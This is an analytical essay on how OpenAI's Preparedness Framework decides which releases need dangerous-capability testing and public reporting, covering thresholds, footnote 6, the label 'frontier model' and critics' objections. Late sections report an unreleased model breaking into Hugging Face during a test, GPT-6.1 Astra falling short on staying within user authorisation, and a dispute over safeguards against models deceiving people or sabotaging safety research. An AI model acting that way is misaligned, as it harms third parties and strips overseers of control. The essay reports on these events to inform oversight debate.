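# How OpenAI decides which model releases are frontier and require preparedness reporting

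## What OpenAI's rules say about which releases must be tested and reported

OpenAI tests its most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before it releases them. It checks, for instance, whether a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, or carry out a cyberattack without human guidance. The company's policy for this testing is its Preparedness Framework, which it wrote and can change itself. A beta version came out in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. OpenAI publishes the results mainly in system cards, which are documents describing a model's safety testing.

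The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments. Under version 2, OpenAI compiles the results into a Capabilities Report, and the SAG considers whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented route to such harm. If a model crosses either threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report on how it will contain the risk, which the SAG reviews before recommending what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release the model, and the board of directors can reverse that decision.

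These procedures apply only if a release falls under the framework. Which releases OpenAI must test and which results it must publish are separate questions, and since 2023 the company has answered them in different words and sometimes in different documents. OpenAI may therefore have tested a model that has no system card, and it can commit to testing a release without committing to publish the results.

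### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to red-team "all major public releases of new models within scope", which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. This testing would include biological and cyber risks. The companies also promised to publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they pose to society. According to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows technology policy, these reports would cover "all new significant model public releases".

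Testing was required for "major" releases and reporting for "significant" ones. Neither word narrowed the scope much further, because another clause had already limited commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written by Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, quotes this clause as a definition of frontier models.

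Taken literally, the definition is very narrow. A model has to be better overall than every other model on the market, from any company. A model that equals the market leader at a tenth of the price is out of scope, and so is one that leads only in biology. The White House's later *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), published that September, instead compared a new model with the most advanced model of the company making the promise, so a firm that trailed the industry still had to test and report each time it surpassed its own best model. OpenAI had signed the July text, under which a stronger model from a rival could take OpenAI's next release out of scope even if it was the best model OpenAI had ever made.

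### The beta framework of December 2023

Five months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a much wider duty to test. It tracked four kinds of risk, each graded from low to critical: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI said it would run evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change". This included whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

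Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency, roughly by multiplying the two. If a training run uses 1.5 times the computation of its predecessor, and its algorithm gets 1.5 times as much out of each operation, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. That exceeds the threshold, though neither change would have done so alone.

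The doubling is only an example, so a smaller run that made a model noticeably better at chemistry would also have called for tests. OpenAI did not specify whether to measure the doubling from the last model tested, the last model released or the largest model it had, and the choice could matter. If each model in a series is trained with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step is a doubling, but the second model after the baseline uses 3.24 times the baseline's compute. The general wording about non-trivial changes would presumably have covered such a series anyway.

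The duty applied during training as well, so it did not depend on whether OpenAI planned to sell the model. Nor did it depend on a label such as "frontier models", a phrase OpenAI used only in passing in the beta.

The beta framework says little about publishing results. Results went into a scorecard that OpenAI would keep up to date, and into a monthly report for the SAG, the company's leadership and the board. OpenAI promised that the board could see reports and decisions, and that staff could see them with redactions. It also promised audits by independent third parties. The framework mentions system cards once, in a list of existing safety processes. The promise to publish was in the July commitments, which OpenAI said the framework was one more way of meeting. At the end of 2023, OpenAI therefore had a broad duty to test under the framework and a narrow duty to report under the July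 commitments.

### Version 2: which deployments the framework covers

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta's triggers with a rule about deployments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025, section 3.2) covers a new or updated deployment if it has "a plausible chance" of reaching one of the capability thresholds and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks associated with that threshold. OpenAI calls these covered deployments. Every covered model goes through automated tests before release, and the SAG can ask for deeper work, such as red-teaming by human experts or laboratory studies.

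Both halves of that rule reduce the number of releases that must be tested. The thresholds are High and Critical, in three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model improved from poor to mediocre at planning cyberattacks, the beta required tests because the change was non-trivial. Version 2 requires none if OpenAI thinks the model has no plausible chance of reaching High. The company gives no figure for what makes a chance plausible, and someone has to make that judgement before the tests that would settle it. Whether to test therefore depends on a prediction, usually based on evidence such as ordinary benchmark scores or the record of a similar model.

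Because of the condition about Safeguards Reports, the general rule on its own covers fewer releases as OpenAI writes more of these reports. Suppose a model reaches High in biology and OpenAI writes a report on its safeguards. If a successor has about the same knowledge of biology and the same safeguards, the general rule, read literally, covers it only if it might reach a further threshold, such as High in cybersecurity or Critical in biology. A sensible reason for this is that many safeguards carry over from one release to the next, as OpenAI points out elsewhere in the document. But the company again judges whether an old report still fits a new model.

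OpenAI then gives four examples of covered deployments. The first is "every frontier model" that it plans to deploy externally, such as o1 and o3. Both are reasoning models, which OpenAI trains to work through a problem at length before answering. Version 2 doesn't define a frontier model or give any guidance beyond these two names. It sets no criterion based on benchmark scores, compute, or comparison with rivals or OpenAI's own previous release. It does define severe harm and give five criteria for what counts as a Tracked Category.

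The framework doesn't define "frontier model", and it uses the phrase as an example of a covered deployment, not as the test for coverage. If OpenAI calls a model frontier and plans to release it, the framework covers it, because the wording includes "every" such model. The framework also covers a model that nobody would call frontier if that model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no Safeguards Report deals with. Saying that a model isn't frontier is therefore not enough to justify skipping the tests. OpenAI would need to show that the model has no plausible chance of reaching High, or that existing safeguards already deal with the risk.

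The next example is agentic systems, which take actions such as browsing the web or running code. OpenAI covers any that substantially increase what the most capable systems can do, including significant agents that only its own staff use. OpenAI mentions purely internal use only in this one of its four examples, and it means that a duty to test can arise without any public release.

The framework can also cover an unchanged model if OpenAI significantly changes the conditions of its use. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone could then copy and alter), and adding significant new features. The change must be large enough that the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report is "no longer reasonably applicable". This rule is sound because test results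 describe a model under particular conditions, and a person who can retrain the model may get it to do things that an ordinary user cannot.

The remaining example covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) that show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A strict reading excludes a large increase that OpenAI had planned for, though the general rule could still cover it. OpenAI may also miss an unexpected increase if it does not look for one, so the example works only if OpenAI measures capability to some extent in releases it believes to be exempt, which the framework does not require.

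Footnote 6, which is attached to this example, matters a lot in practice because many of the models a company ships are derived from earlier ones. OpenAI writes there that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent that did not cross High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Quantizing a model means storing its weights with less numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run.

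"Additional safety measures" probably means tests, so OpenAI need not put these descendants through the full set, though the footnote does not say so explicitly. The footnote is in a section headed "Testing scope". The phrase could also mean safeguards, but then the footnote would add almost nothing, because the parent was below High and needed none, and a descendant with no significant gain would be in the same position.

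The exemption in footnote 6 also covers only descendants of models that OpenAI "previously determined not to cross" the High threshold. If the parent has crossed it, even in one category, the exemption does not apply, and OpenAI would have to use the general rule and argue that the parent's Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. That argument is harder to make because it depends on the safeguards working as well for the new model as for the old one.

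Version 2 also covers models still in development, though its commitment is weaker than the beta's. If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before external release, OpenAI will choose a suitable checkpoint (a saved state of the model partway through training) and apply the framework to it.

Version 2 drops the trigger based on a doubling of effective compute, and its change log, which lists twelve key changes, does not mention the removal. OpenAI writes in the introduction that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". That would be a fair reason to distrust a trigger based on training compute, but OpenAI does not make the connection. It has since treated the absence as deliberate. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and European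 law, notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the compute thresholds those laws use.

### Who decides the doubtful cases

Many of the framework's terms are open to judgement, and Version 2 gives the SAG the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The SAG only makes recommendations about releasing a model, so on paper it has more power over coverage than over deployment.

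The appendix on decision-making qualifies some of this. It makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for "all final decisions" and says leadership can act without the SAG, so the SAG cannot block a decision by delaying. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final call when the group needs one. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. The SAG is an internal body whose members depend on the executives they advise, though this does not make it a rubber stamp, and its members may well know more about the risks than anyone outside the company.

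The SAG has a say in whether the framework covers a release only when the case is ambiguous, and version 2 does not assign anyone to identify ambiguous cases. If a product team considers an update plainly routine, the framework has no step that sends it to the SAG. Employees who disagree can raise a concern under a company policy and ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendations. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning internally, but it does not promise to tell the public when it has considered a release and found it outside the framework.

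### What version 2 promises to publish

In section 5.2, OpenAI promises to release information about its Preparedness Framework results "for major deployments". The promise does not define "major" or refer back to covered deployments. A deployment could be major because the model is powerful, because hundreds of millions of people will use it, or because the company launches it with a press event.

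Where the promise applies, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations for each Tracked Category, its reasons for the decision to deploy and any other decisive context. For a model beyond High, it will also publish information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Section 5.2 sets no deadline and does not require the information to appear in a system card, so a shorter or later document could satisfy it.

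OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2 on the day of its release, says the company will continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". This wording of the promise is stricter about timing, since "with" suggests the same day. It also replaces "major deployments" with "frontier model", the term that section 3.2 uses for testing. The post lists releases for which OpenAI had already published findings this way: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research, and GPT-4.5, though whether GPT-4.5 counted as a frontier model was later disputed.

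The list suggests that OpenAI uses the term broadly. Operator and deep research are agents, which are products built around a model, and o3-mini is a small, cheap member of its family. If all of these were frontier model releases, the promise in the post extends to smaller models and to products built around models. But the text could also mean only that OpenAI had sometimes published more than it had to, in which case the list is very weak evidence of which releases the promise covers.

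### One release under both rules

A hypothetical case shows how the rules on testing and publishing differ. Suppose OpenAI released a model, M, a year ago, tested it, found it below High in every category and published a system card. The company now decides to let business customers fine-tune M on their own data. M keeps its name, and OpenAI announces the change in one line of its developer notes.

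The framework covers this change, so OpenAI has to test M. The example about frontier models doesn't apply, because M is no longer among the company's most capable models, but the example about changed conditions of use names fine-tuning. The earlier Capabilities Report describes M as OpenAI trained it. A customer with a collection of laboratory protocols might fine-tune a version that is considerably better at virology, and if M was not far below High to begin with, that version could plausibly reach High. M has no Safeguards Report, because it never needed one. OpenAI has to run its automated tests, preferably on versions of M that it has fine-tuned as a malicious customer would, and send a new Capabilities Report to the SAG. Suppose the scores stay below the level that would signal High, and the SAG recommends no further action.

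OpenAI has to publish any of this only if switching on fine-tuning for a year-old model counts as a "major deployment", and the company could reasonably say that it does not. The wording in the April 2025 post does not cover this case, because no model has been released. OpenAI would have done everything section 3.2 requires, but the old system card would remain the only public record. Outsiders could not distinguish this from a case in which the company switched on fine-tuning and tested nothing.

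If OpenAI distilled M into a much cheaper model instead of opening it to fine-tuning, and made the new model the default for every free user of ChatGPT, the deployment would be about as major as a deployment gets by number of users. But M was below High, nobody would have reason to suspect a jump in capability, and footnote 6 would apply. Section 5.2 would then call for publishing results that section 3.2 did not require OpenAI to produce. OpenAI could point to M's system card, run the tests anyway, or decide that the deployment was not major, and Version 2 does not settle which it should do.

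### Which version is in force

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was still in force in early December 2026, though OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. In May 2026 OpenAI had called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI decided on the rewrite after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and after another model, Astra, looked as though it might reach Critical in cybersecurity. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI maintained that its new safety measures were part of a wider tightening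 of standards and not only a response to the breach.

The remark about December 2023 does not fit the coverage rules well, because the general test in section 3.2, its four examples and footnote 6 all date from April 2025. Neither report mentions a change to them, so it is unclear whether the rewrite will affect which releases OpenAI must test.

No version 3 had appeared by early December, and OpenAI kept applying the April 2025 version. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical threshold and linked to the page on that version. OpenAI had written there that it expected, but did not commit, to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It designated Astra before making that update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes how the company contains models during research, tests their alignment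 and monitors them in internal use, and protects against misuse once they are public.

The beta applies to anything OpenAI released between 18 December 2023 and 15 April 2025, and version 2 applies to anything it has released since.

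## Why OpenAI says some releases need no new report

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a spokesperson said it would get no separate system card because it "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). That statement doesn't explain why only frontier models need one, but OpenAI makes the argument in pieces across the framework, several system cards and remarks by staff. It argues that preparedness testing exists to catch new risks of severe harm, and that a model weaker than one it has already tested and safeguarded adds no such risk. OpenAI therefore thinks it should put its effort into models that might cross a new threshold.

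### The argument from marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. Suppose OpenAI already sells model A, which it has tested, and then releases model B, which is less capable in biology and has the same safeguards. Someone who wants help with a pathogen gains nothing from B, because the more capable A is still available. A full set of tests on B would show only that it is less capable than a model OpenAI has already judged safe to sell.

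OpenAI has used this kind of comparison even for large models. In the system card for GPT-4.5, which it called its largest and most knowledgeable model yet, OpenAI (2025) reported that its tests found no "significant increase in safety risk compared to existing models".

A model exempt from preparedness reporting may still undergo other safety work. OpenAI explains in version 2 that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms. Working on weak models would also leave its biosecurity experts less time for strong ones.

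The argument would be dangerous if the thresholds rose as existing models became more capable, because each new model could then pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last. OpenAI avoids this in biology by measuring the High threshold against the tools available in 2021. A model that gives a novice real help in making a known biological weapon counts as High even if other models already give the same help. OpenAI compares a model with existing ones only when deciding whether a release needs fresh tests and safeguards.

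I think the weakest point is the word "weaker", because a less capable model can still be more useful to an attacker. Suppose a strong model finds a working exploit in 20% of attempts at $10 an attempt, and a small one in 5% of attempts at $1. Each success costs $50 on average with the strong model and $20 with the small one. OpenAI considers cost in its criteria for Tracked Categories, asking whether existing tools could cause the same harm at the same scale and cost. A cheaper model with lower scores could therefore add risk in cybersecurity, where the High threshold partly concerns scaling up attacks.

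### How a release inherits an earlier finding

An early form of this reasoning appears in the o1 system card of December 2024. OpenAI (2024) ran its preparedness tests on a near-final checkpoint of o1, then trained the model further before release. The further training improved how well o1 followed instructions and formats, and the base model stayed the same, so OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, who said that preparedness evaluations are meant to certify that models are not dangerous, more than to show what they can do. If the tests only have to rule out danger, a result for one version can cover another that is no more dangerous. OpenAI judged that the release version of o1 was no more dangerous based on the kind of training it had added, without repeating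 the preparedness tests.

The GPT-5 family is an example of inheritance under version 2. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry at launch and put safeguards in place. GPT-5.1 followed in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company continued to treat the new models as High in that category and kept the corresponding safeguards.

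Version 2 has six thresholds, High and Critical in each of three categories. The safeguards for GPT-5 already addressed High in biology, which left five that could bring GPT-5.1 under the general rule. OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints and concluded that the models had no "plausible chance" of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. That also rules out Critical in both, so only Critical in biology remained.

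The Critical threshold is far above High, which covers models that help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process through laboratory equipment without human intervention. OpenAI did not discuss Critical separately in the addendum. If it saw no plausible chance of GPT-5.1 reaching Critical, the general rule did not cover the release. OpenAI published a short preparedness finding anyway, either because it regarded GPT-5.1 as a frontier model or because it sometimes reports more than the rule requires.

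With another Safeguards Report, for High in cybersecurity, a successor could trigger the rule by reaching any of four thresholds instead of five. OpenAI has since designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level. Once a report addresses that level too, no successor can trigger the rule through cybersecurity, however good it is at attacking computer systems. A family with reports for High in biology and both levels in cybersecurity would have three thresholds left: Critical in biology, and High and Critical in self-improvement.

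By then, the requirement to test depends mainly on the example in section 3.2 that covers "every frontier model". A much stronger successor might reach no new threshold, so whether OpenAI had to test it could depend on whether OpenAI called it frontier. The undefined label therefore matters more as the company's models become more dangerous, which is awkward for a framework built around thresholds.

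The shrinking rule can reasonably be defended on the grounds that OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and if they work, a somewhat better successor behind the same safeguards should be safe as well. But no safeguard works every time, and the remaining risk is roughly the chance that the safeguards fail multiplied by the harm the model could then do. If the safeguards are just as likely to fail but the model could do more harm, the risk rises without crossing any threshold. OpenAI recognises this elsewhere in version 2, which requires the SAG to consider a model's level of capability when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. A report on GPT-5 would be good evidence about a successor of similar ability, but weaker evidence about one that was much better at biology.

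The safeguards can change too. User monitoring and access limits sit outside the model, so OpenAI can carry them over largely unchanged. Refusals come from training, so further training can strengthen or weaken them. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 against known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals, the Instant version did better than its predecessor and the Thinking version did about as well. On other tests, the Thinking version did slightly worse at avoiding hateful and sexual content. None of these results is specifically about biology, but they show why OpenAI has to check each time that the safeguards are still the same.

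### The gap in footnote 6

Footnote 6 exempts derivatives only if OpenAI has found the parent to be below High. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 after the SAG found that neither reached High in any category. The footnote therefore covers a distilled or fine-tuned version of o3.

A derivative of GPT-5 doesn't meet the footnote's condition, which requires OpenAI to have determined that the parent model did not cross the threshold. OpenAI may treat a model as High without being sure that it is. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. In such a case, OpenAI has not determined whether the parent crossed the threshold, so the condition is not met.

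The exemption might still apply in part if the footnote is read one category at a time. GPT-5 was below High in cybersecurity, so a derivative might be exempt there and need attention only in biology. The phrase "a High capability threshold" could allow this reading. OpenAI did not rely on that reading for GPT-5.1, or at least not on that reading alone, since it evaluated checkpoints in the two categories where GPT-5 had been below High.

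The gap probably exists because OpenAI wrote the footnote in April 2025, when it believed that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. Every possible parent model was below High at the time, so the footnote covered derivatives of everything the company sold. Only the general rule applies to derivatives of GPT-5.

The general rule is stricter than footnote 6 in one respect, because OpenAI needs a Safeguards Report that fits the new model. But if the report fits, the rule doesn't cover a derivative unless it might reach a further threshold. The derivative could then be exempt from the required tests even though its parent was dangerous enough to need safeguards. Footnote 6 has an explicit exception for a significant increase in capability. Under the general rule, a large increase between High and Critical matters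 only if it makes the old report inadequate, or if it was unexpected and so matches another of OpenAI's examples.

### More releases and less time for each

OpenAI's practical argument is that it releases models too often to study each one in depth. It wrote in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that advances in reasoning let it develop and deploy better models "more often than ever." In the post announcing the framework, it added that some improvements came without major new training runs.

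OpenAI relies mainly on automated tests. It sets a score in advance, called an indicative threshold, that would suggest a model has reached High or Critical capability. If a covered model stays below that score, the SAG may conclude that no further action is needed. OpenAI also uses slower expert studies periodically, partly to check that the automated tests still measure the right thing. Johannes Heidecke, whom The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* calls the company's chief of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". OpenAI published the updated framework shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

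I find this argument convincing for the expensive studies. It would make little sense to recruit volunteers for a months-long laboratory trial each time OpenAI improves a model's formatting. The argument is a much weaker reason to skip automated tests, which OpenAI can rerun cheaply. Accepting it also makes the periodic deep studies more important, because if OpenAI has set an indicative threshold too high, every release since the last deep study may have passed only because of that error.

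Writing reports also takes time. Roon gave this as a reason for the mismatch in the o1 card, saying that progress was so rapid "that we must write more of these model cards", as quoted by Mowshowitz. A defender of OpenAI could add that readers have limited time too. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational on 22 January 2026 by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. A full preparedness report on that change would be nearly useless, and fifty such reports a year would make it easier to miss the one about a model that had reached a new threshold.

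But a company can publish a short report instead of none. In the preparedness section of the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI took three sentences to explain which finding carries over and where it looked for a change. An explanation that short for every new model would not bury important information. If a release changes only the model's personality, the release note is probably enough.

### What OpenAI would have to do

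If OpenAI believes a derivative adds no new risk, it needs to run the same tests on the derivative and its parent under the same conditions. Version 2 already describes suitable conditions for covered models, including the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The last condition matters because a derivative that refuses more questions will score lower on an ordinary test even if it is equally capable.

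The comparison also has to be recent. OpenAI regards a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A finding that the parent was below High in 2025 may be out of date by 2026, even if the parent hasn't changed. When there is a chain of derivatives, OpenAI should compare the newest with the last model it tested fully. If the indicative threshold is 60 and the last fully tested model scored 45, four successive gains of four points bring the score to 61, although no single gain looks significant.

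OpenAI would also need routine checks to notice when a derivative improves unexpectedly and so needs a new test. The closest thing to this is in the Frontier Governance Framework, which says that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model, to see whether it needs more safeguards or an updated report. For the argument from marginal risk to work, OpenAI would have to commit to running these evaluations.

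Under the same document, OpenAI must reconsider reports on its most capable models every six months. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The first two exceptions follow from the argument about marginal risk, provided that OpenAI has checked that they apply. The third is about workload, since a model due for replacement in three weeks may still have become more dangerous.

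OpenAI has already agreed to disclose a similar kind of decision. Version 2 of the framework allows it to adjust its own safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, on the ground that the rival has already raised the risk to the world. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, find that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's reasoning is much the same when it relies on one of its own earlier models to decide that a release needs no new tests, but the framework doesn't require it to tell anyone about that decision.

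## Why critics say the label is applied for convenience

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, Zvi Mowshowitz found no mention of safety in what the company published about it. In *GPT-4.1 is a mini upgrade*, Mowshowitz (2025) thought the model itself was fine because it added very little risk to what was already on sale. He guessed that OpenAI's safety testers were busy with o3 and o4-mini, but he objected to having to guess: "I assume. But, I don't know." He thought even one sentence saying that OpenAI had run its usual tests and found no added risk would have helped, and he hated the precedent of leaving it out.

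Mowshowitz therefore accepts the argument from marginal risk, at least for this model, but objects to how OpenAI uses it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, trusts the company less. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he says that OpenAI "historically abandons its promises whenever convenient" and advises readers to expect it to do whatever its leadership wants. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz calls version 2 a "trust us" document because leadership can make any decision it likes and can also rewrite the framework. He credits OpenAI with being open about this.

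Both writers are judging the whole framework. Neither objects that it leaves "frontier model" undefined, and Stein-Perlman calls the clause on testing scope "good" because it applies so widely. The argument that OpenAI applies the label for convenience has to be put together from their complaints and from disputes over similar decisions.

### An undefined word, interpreted by its author

A clause that covers "every frontier model" applies only to the models OpenAI considers "frontier". A dispute in February 2026 concerned how the company interprets its own wording. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required such a model to have special safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026)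 that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous".

OpenAI reads the wording as requiring the safeguards only if the model can also work autonomously over long periods. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Brittney Gallagher points out that OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. A requirement that depends on it might never take effect. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the question before the model shipped.

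OpenAI wrote an unclear safeguards rule and then chose the reading that let it release GPT-5.3-Codex. The term "frontier model" leaves OpenAI even more room for interpretation, because version 2 of the Preparedness Framework gives only two examples and no definition. But OpenAI has also applied the term broadly, as in April 2025, when it listed the small o3-mini among its frontier releases. It published its reading of the safeguards rule in the GPT-5.3-Codex safety report, so critics could contest it, whereas its reason for exempting GPT-4.1 came out in a spokesperson's remark to TechCrunch.

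### What OpenAI saves when the answer is no

Gallagher mainly argues that incentives are a problem because the company that gains most from a release also decides what counts as safe enough and whether the model has met that standard. Her best evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the counterpart to the Preparedness Framework at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. He said Anthropic's original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but that he did not believe the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. His account is good evidence that the pressure exists, but not that anyone gave in to it.

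A positive finding can be expensive. After OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it paused some internal work on the model, and Fortune (2026) reports that tighter security for testing and training took "substantial engineering work". Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. But those are the costs for a model at the top of the scale. Exempting a small model saves little money, because it avoids only a round of automated tests and a short document.

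The larger benefit of not testing a model would be avoiding a score that suggests High capability, which would oblige OpenAI to act under its framework. If OpenAI published nothing, critics would also have no results to challenge.

However, OpenAI has repeatedly made the decision that was more burdensome for it. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity while stating in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. It designated Astra as Critical, which obliged it to strengthen the safeguards. It then held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. These cases count against the claim that OpenAI always takes the easier option. But all three were leading models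 that OpenAI had already tested, and nobody would have believed a claim that Astra was not frontier. The cases are therefore good evidence of how OpenAI responds to bad results, but very little evidence of how it chooses which releases to test.

### Decisions that leave no public trace

When OpenAI publishes nothing about a release, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the model and found it harmless, judged without testing that the model was too weak to matter, or never considered its risks. Readers can compare the system cards that OpenAI has published, but they would also need to know why it left other releases out to check whether it applies one standard to all of them.

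This objection is the strongest because it does not depend on anyone's motives. If a company keeps its reasoning private, outsiders cannot check it, however conscientious the company is.

The problem also affects much graver decisions than whether to skip a system card. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. He had to ask publicly, "Does OpenAI dispute that critical designation?" The founder of the Midas Project also thought the models met those criteria on a plain reading of the framework. If outsiders could not tell what OpenAI had concluded about a model that attacked another company, they are unlikely to learn what it concluded about a cheaper version of an old one.

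OpenAI has also not been open about some changes to the rules. In the beta framework, it promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned for misuse, and Stein-Perlman says it ignored that part of the promise. Adler, quoted by CyberScoop, accepted that people can disagree about whether such tests are needed and thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it without following it. But he wanted OpenAI "to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment". Mowshowitz warns readers not to rely on the change log in version 2, which he found incomplete.

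OpenAI could reply that a full explanation might reveal trade secrets, such as which model it distilled from which, or help an attacker choose a target. Those risks would justify omitting details, but they would hardly justify omitting the fact that OpenAI had considered a release and exempted it.

### Weaker overall and still more dangerous

Mowshowitz also worried about GPT-4.1 because lower cost and higher speed can create "what are effectively new risks" by making some actions practical or profitable for the first time. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, claimed after the launch that developers could do work of GPT-4o's quality at 1/25 of the cost. Mowshowitz called the claim bold but biased. If it is right, a budget that used to buy an attacker 40 attempts at finding a usable software flaw would now buy 1,000. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least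 one success would rise from about 4% to about 63%, even with a model no more capable than before.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can easily tell a success from a failure. These assumptions often hold for software, where an exploit either runs or doesn't, but much less so for biology, where a novice with a thousand candidate protocols would need a laboratory to find out which worked. Wider access raises risk in both fields, because a free product reaches people who would never have paid for the older model, and a few of them will want to misuse it.

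A cheaper model may also have weaker safeguards. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company had successfully applied its existing protections to GPT-4.1. SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, later found the model three times more likely than its predecessor to allow misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such a result, and the finding concerns how readily the model allowed misuse, not whether it could cause severe harm. Still, the finding is relevant to the argument from marginal risk, which works only if the safeguards have stayed the same.

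A model's overall rank can also hide its strength in one field. The research group Epoch AI, whose results Mowshowitz reproduces, found that GPT-4.1 and its mini version both outscored the larger GPT-4.5 on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The same could happen in a field where a model's skill can cause harm, such as cybersecurity.

This objection is stronger against OpenAI's reason for exempting GPT-4.1 than against the framework. OpenAI's reason concerned the model's general standing, whereas the framework's general rule is to assess each category separately.

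### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same denial. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects.

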